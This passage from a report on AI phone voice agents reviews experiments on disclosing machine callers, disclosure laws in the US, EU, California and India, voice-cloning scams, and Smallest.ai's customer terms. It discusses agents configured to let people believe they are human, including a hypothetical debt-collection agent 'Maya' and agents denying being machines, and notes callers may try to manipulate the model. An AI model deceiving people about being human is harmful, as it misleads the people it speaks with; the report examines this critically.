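Recruiters knew which interviews the agent had conducted and gave those applicants higher scores, so leniency might explain some of the extra offers. It is less likely to explain all of them, because among applicants who accepted an offer, those the agent had interviewed were still 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be employed a month later. In a revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

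Among applicants given a choice of interviewer, 78% chose the agent. That figure may overstate their preference for it, because applicants who did not choose in time got a call from the agent, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted, so continuing with the agent was the easy option. Applicants rated the agent's interviews as less natural, but they were about as likely to recommend the firm, and 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% after human interviews. These ratings come from a survey that only 14% of those invited completed. In addition, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they would not talk to an AI.

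A third result, from debt collection, is the closest to Smallest.ai's best-documented business. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender whose machine callers had a voice that borrowers could easily recognize as synthetic. From day two to day five, machines called half the borrowers in a random sample of larger overdue debts, and people called the other half. From day six, people called everyone.

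| Experiment | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Loan renewal sales | Machine that disclosed at the start vs. one that did not | Purchases down 79.7% |
| Truck dispatch | Machine that disclosed at the start vs. one that did not | Chance of a response down about 11% |
| Job interviews | Machine that disclosed at the start vs. a person | Offers up from 8.70% to 9.73% |
| Overdue loans | Recognizable machine vs. a person | Repayments 12 percentage points lower by day five |

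The last figure is repayments as a share of the overdue balance. The gap shrank to 0.8 percentage points by day 30, after people had taken over the calls, but barely narrowed further over the next 11 months. On the first call they answered, borrowers called by a machine were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those called by a person, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

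### Why the results differ

The sales and interview experiments do not contradict each other, because they made different comparisons. Luo and colleagues compared a machine that disclosed it was a machine with one that did not. Jabarian and Henkel compared an agent that always disclosed this with a person, so their experiment cannot show whether job offers would have been higher still without disclosure.

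The people on the phone also had different reasons to stay on the line. Customers who got an unexpected sales call lost nothing by hanging up, and learning that the caller was a machine gave them a reason to do so. Job applicants risked losing the job if they hung up. They also knew that a person would make the hiring decision, which probably made it easier to accept a machine asking the questions. Truck drivers looking for loads had something to gain from the call too, and their 11% drop was far smaller than the one in sales.

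The studies' timing may also explain some of the difference. The sales experiment dates from 2019 or before and used highly structured calls, while the 2025 interviewer used a language model that could ask follow-up questions. Since customers with earlier AI experience minded disclosure less even in 2019, the penalty has probably shrunk. Nobody has repeated the sales experiment with a current voice agent to test this.

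The debt result is the most troubling for disclosure. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, or less ashamed of breaking one. But the voice was not the only difference between the lender's software and its human callers. The software was crude, sorting whatever borrowers said into seven categories, and the human callers made nearly one more call a day to each borrower. If the explanation about promises is even partly right, a lender could collect more by letting borrowers believe the caller is human, because they would feel obliged to someone who does not exist. A shop processing a return has much less to gain from that belief.

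### What the law requires

The main US federal rule on automated calls, set by the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, generally requires a business to get the recipient's consent before calling with an artificial voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so the rule covers AI phone agents. The call must also begin by identifying the business responsible for it, but an agent can do that by saying "this is Northside Loans" without revealing that it is software.

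In 2024 the FCC proposed a further rule that would require callers to disclose the use of AI. The voice agent vendor AgentVoice (2025) still described it as a proposal in its November 2025 terms. The 2024 ruling may also carry less weight in court, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the law. The law covers calls that a business places, so it does not protect the woman who phones the shop about her jacket.

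The European Union goes further. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people learn by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with AI. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The more human a company like Smallest.ai makes its voices sound, the less it can rely on that exception. A voice made to sound robotic with a ring modulator, as Schneier and Raghavan propose, might qualify.

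The "provider" is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds an agent on Hydra and runs it as the bank's own assistant may therefore have the duty itself. A business that uses software to detect callers' emotions must also tell them it is doing so, which matters for anyone using Pulse's emotion labels on European calls.

Article 50 separately requires generated audio to carry a machine-readable mark. Gomez notes that this requirement began applying on December 2, 2026 to systems already on the European market. The mark is of little use to callers because they cannot hear it.

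California has had a bot law since 2019, but it is narrow. According to a California Assembly analysis, it bans using a bot online to sell something or influence a vote with the intent to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity. An ordinary phone call is not online contact in that sense, and a call about a return or a debt is not a sale.

A new California law, AB 1609, fills part of the gap. The governor signed it on September 28, 2026, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a large private business may not present a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the business must say clearly that the chatbot is not human, in the medium the customer is using, so a phone agent has to say it aloud. If a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect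 them within 15 minutes or book a call within one business day.

The law applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only to their customers whose account address is in California. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an earlier, broader version applied the disclosure rule to any operator of a customer service chatbot and required large online businesses to provide human support within five minutes. Penalties are at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether each call counts as a violation. If it does, the penalties could be severe, but otherwise they would be negligible for a company of that size.

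India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic audio and video that people could mistake for real. The rules apply to online intermediaries, including services that let users create such material, and audio must begin with a spoken notice. They were aimed mainly at deepfakes and social media. They might cover Smallest.ai as the supplier of a tool that makes synthetic speech, but they don't clearly require a lender to tell a borrower that the voice on a live call is artificial.

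| Rule | Does it cover a live business call? | Who must say that the voice is AI? |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling, 2024 | Yes, if the business places the call | Nobody. The caller needs consent and must identify the business |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, in both directions | The provider, by design, unless it is obvious |
| California bot law, 2019 | Probably not, because it covers online contact | A person using a bot deceptively to sell or to influence a vote |
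| California AB 1609, from 2027 | Yes, for customer service | The large business |
| India's rules, 2026 | Not clearly | Online intermediaries, for synthetic media |

### An automated call about an overdue loan

Suppose a lender's voice agent phones a man whose payment is two weeks late. It has a natural voice, gives its name as Maya and asks him to promise to pay by Friday.

If the borrower lives in Texas and answers on his cell phone, the lender needs his consent for the automated call. The lender probably has it, because the FCC has long treated a number given on a loan application as permission to call about that loan. The agent must name the lender, and the lender must stop the automated calls if he withdraws his consent. No federal rule on automated calls requires the agent, "Maya", to say that it is software.

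If the borrower lived in California, the 2019 law would not apply. AB 1609 might apply from January if the lender is large enough, but it defines customer service as help with the sale or delivery of goods or services. A call demanding repayment may fall outside that definition, and the text doesn't mention debt collection. The case for disclosure is stronger if he calls the same lender to ask about his balance.

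In Ireland, he would have to be told at the start of the call that Maya is an AI system. In India, where Kogta Financial uses Smallest.ai's agents mainly to collect debts, the synthetic media rules give him no clear right to know.

The law is therefore weakest roughly where the evidence suggests hiding the machine would be most profitable. A lender that wanted to be fair could go beyond the law at little cost by having the agent say at the start that it is a machine, answer truthfully if the borrower asks whether it is a person, and offer to transfer the call to an employee. The Chinese experiment suggests that such a lender might collect less in the first few days, but that employees could recover most of the difference if they took over soon enough.

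### Copied voices and invented ones

Maya's voice could be invented or copied from a particular person. Either kind can mislead the borrower about whether he is talking to a human. A copied voice can also mislead him about who that human is, and it takes something from the person whose voice was copied.

In the best-known American case, New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC issued its ruling on AI voices a few weeks later. A generic voice reading the same script would have been far less persuasive. Barrington and colleagues also found that people have difficulty telling a cloned voice from the real speaker's.

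Official fraud figures do not clearly separate scams that use cloned voices from other impostor scams. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that total includes fake emails, texts and calls from human scammers. Reported losses to impostor scams that used cloned voices were therefore at most $2.95 billion, and probably far lower. Victims often cannot know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, and many never report the crime.

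Even with a speaker's permission to clone his voice, a company can use the clone to deceive the people it calls. A lender could pay a popular loan officer for the right to clone his voice, then use it to call borrowers who know him and would think they were talking to him.

### What Smallest.ai asks of its customers

Smallest.ai leaves most of these decisions to the businesses that use its software. The company's *TCPA compliance* policy requires customers to get any legally required consent before calling someone with an AI voice and, at the start of each call, before recording. They must also respect do-not-call lists and provide "all disclosures required under applicable law" about the artificial voice. The policy doesn't require such disclosures where the law doesn't, as in the Texas call.

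The customer alone is responsible for working out what is lawful in each place it calls, and must cover Smallest.ai's costs if it gets this wrong. This arrangement is common for software suppliers, but it means that a company advertising a human-like model has no general rule that people must be told they are talking to an AI.

Smallest.ai's *Terms of Service* are stricter about impersonation. They ban deceptive deepfakes, unauthorized celebrity voices, financial scams and impersonation intended to defraud. They also forbid customers to submit material that is "fraudulent, false, misleading or deceptive", which could arguably cover an instruction telling the agent to insist that it is human. The terms don't oblige Smallest.ai to monitor customers, but it reserves the right to investigate and to close accounts.

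Under its terms, the company may also choose whether to check consent for voice cloning. It "may require" documents showing that the speaker agreed, and a customer who cannot produce them may lose the cloned voice or the account. Requiring proof before making the clone would protect the speaker better, because Lightning needs only a few seconds of speech, and recordings of almost anyone with a public job are easy to find.

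Smallest.ai's terms also bar customers from using the service for benchmarking or competitive analysis of competing or related products. Read literally, that could stop a customer from checking the company's claims without its permission, whether by comparing Hydra with a rival or by running the listening tests that other voice systems have gone through.

Hydra has few built-in safeguards. In its model card, Smallest AI says that it does not currently moderate the model's content on its servers, and it tells customers to add their own moderation and defenses against callers who try to manipulate the model. Without a transcript from Hydra, a customer that wants to check a sentence before the caller hears it has to hold back the audio and transcribe it, which adds delay. Most would probably check recordings afterward, when the caller has already heard any false promise or denial that the agent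 is a machine.

A customer that wants to disclose that its phone agent is automated would naturally do so in Hydra's opening greeting, but the disclosure could be cut off there. An interruption cancels the greeting, and people who answer the phone tend to say "Hello?" more than once. Playing a short recorded notice before the customer's software connects the call to Hydra would avoid the problem.
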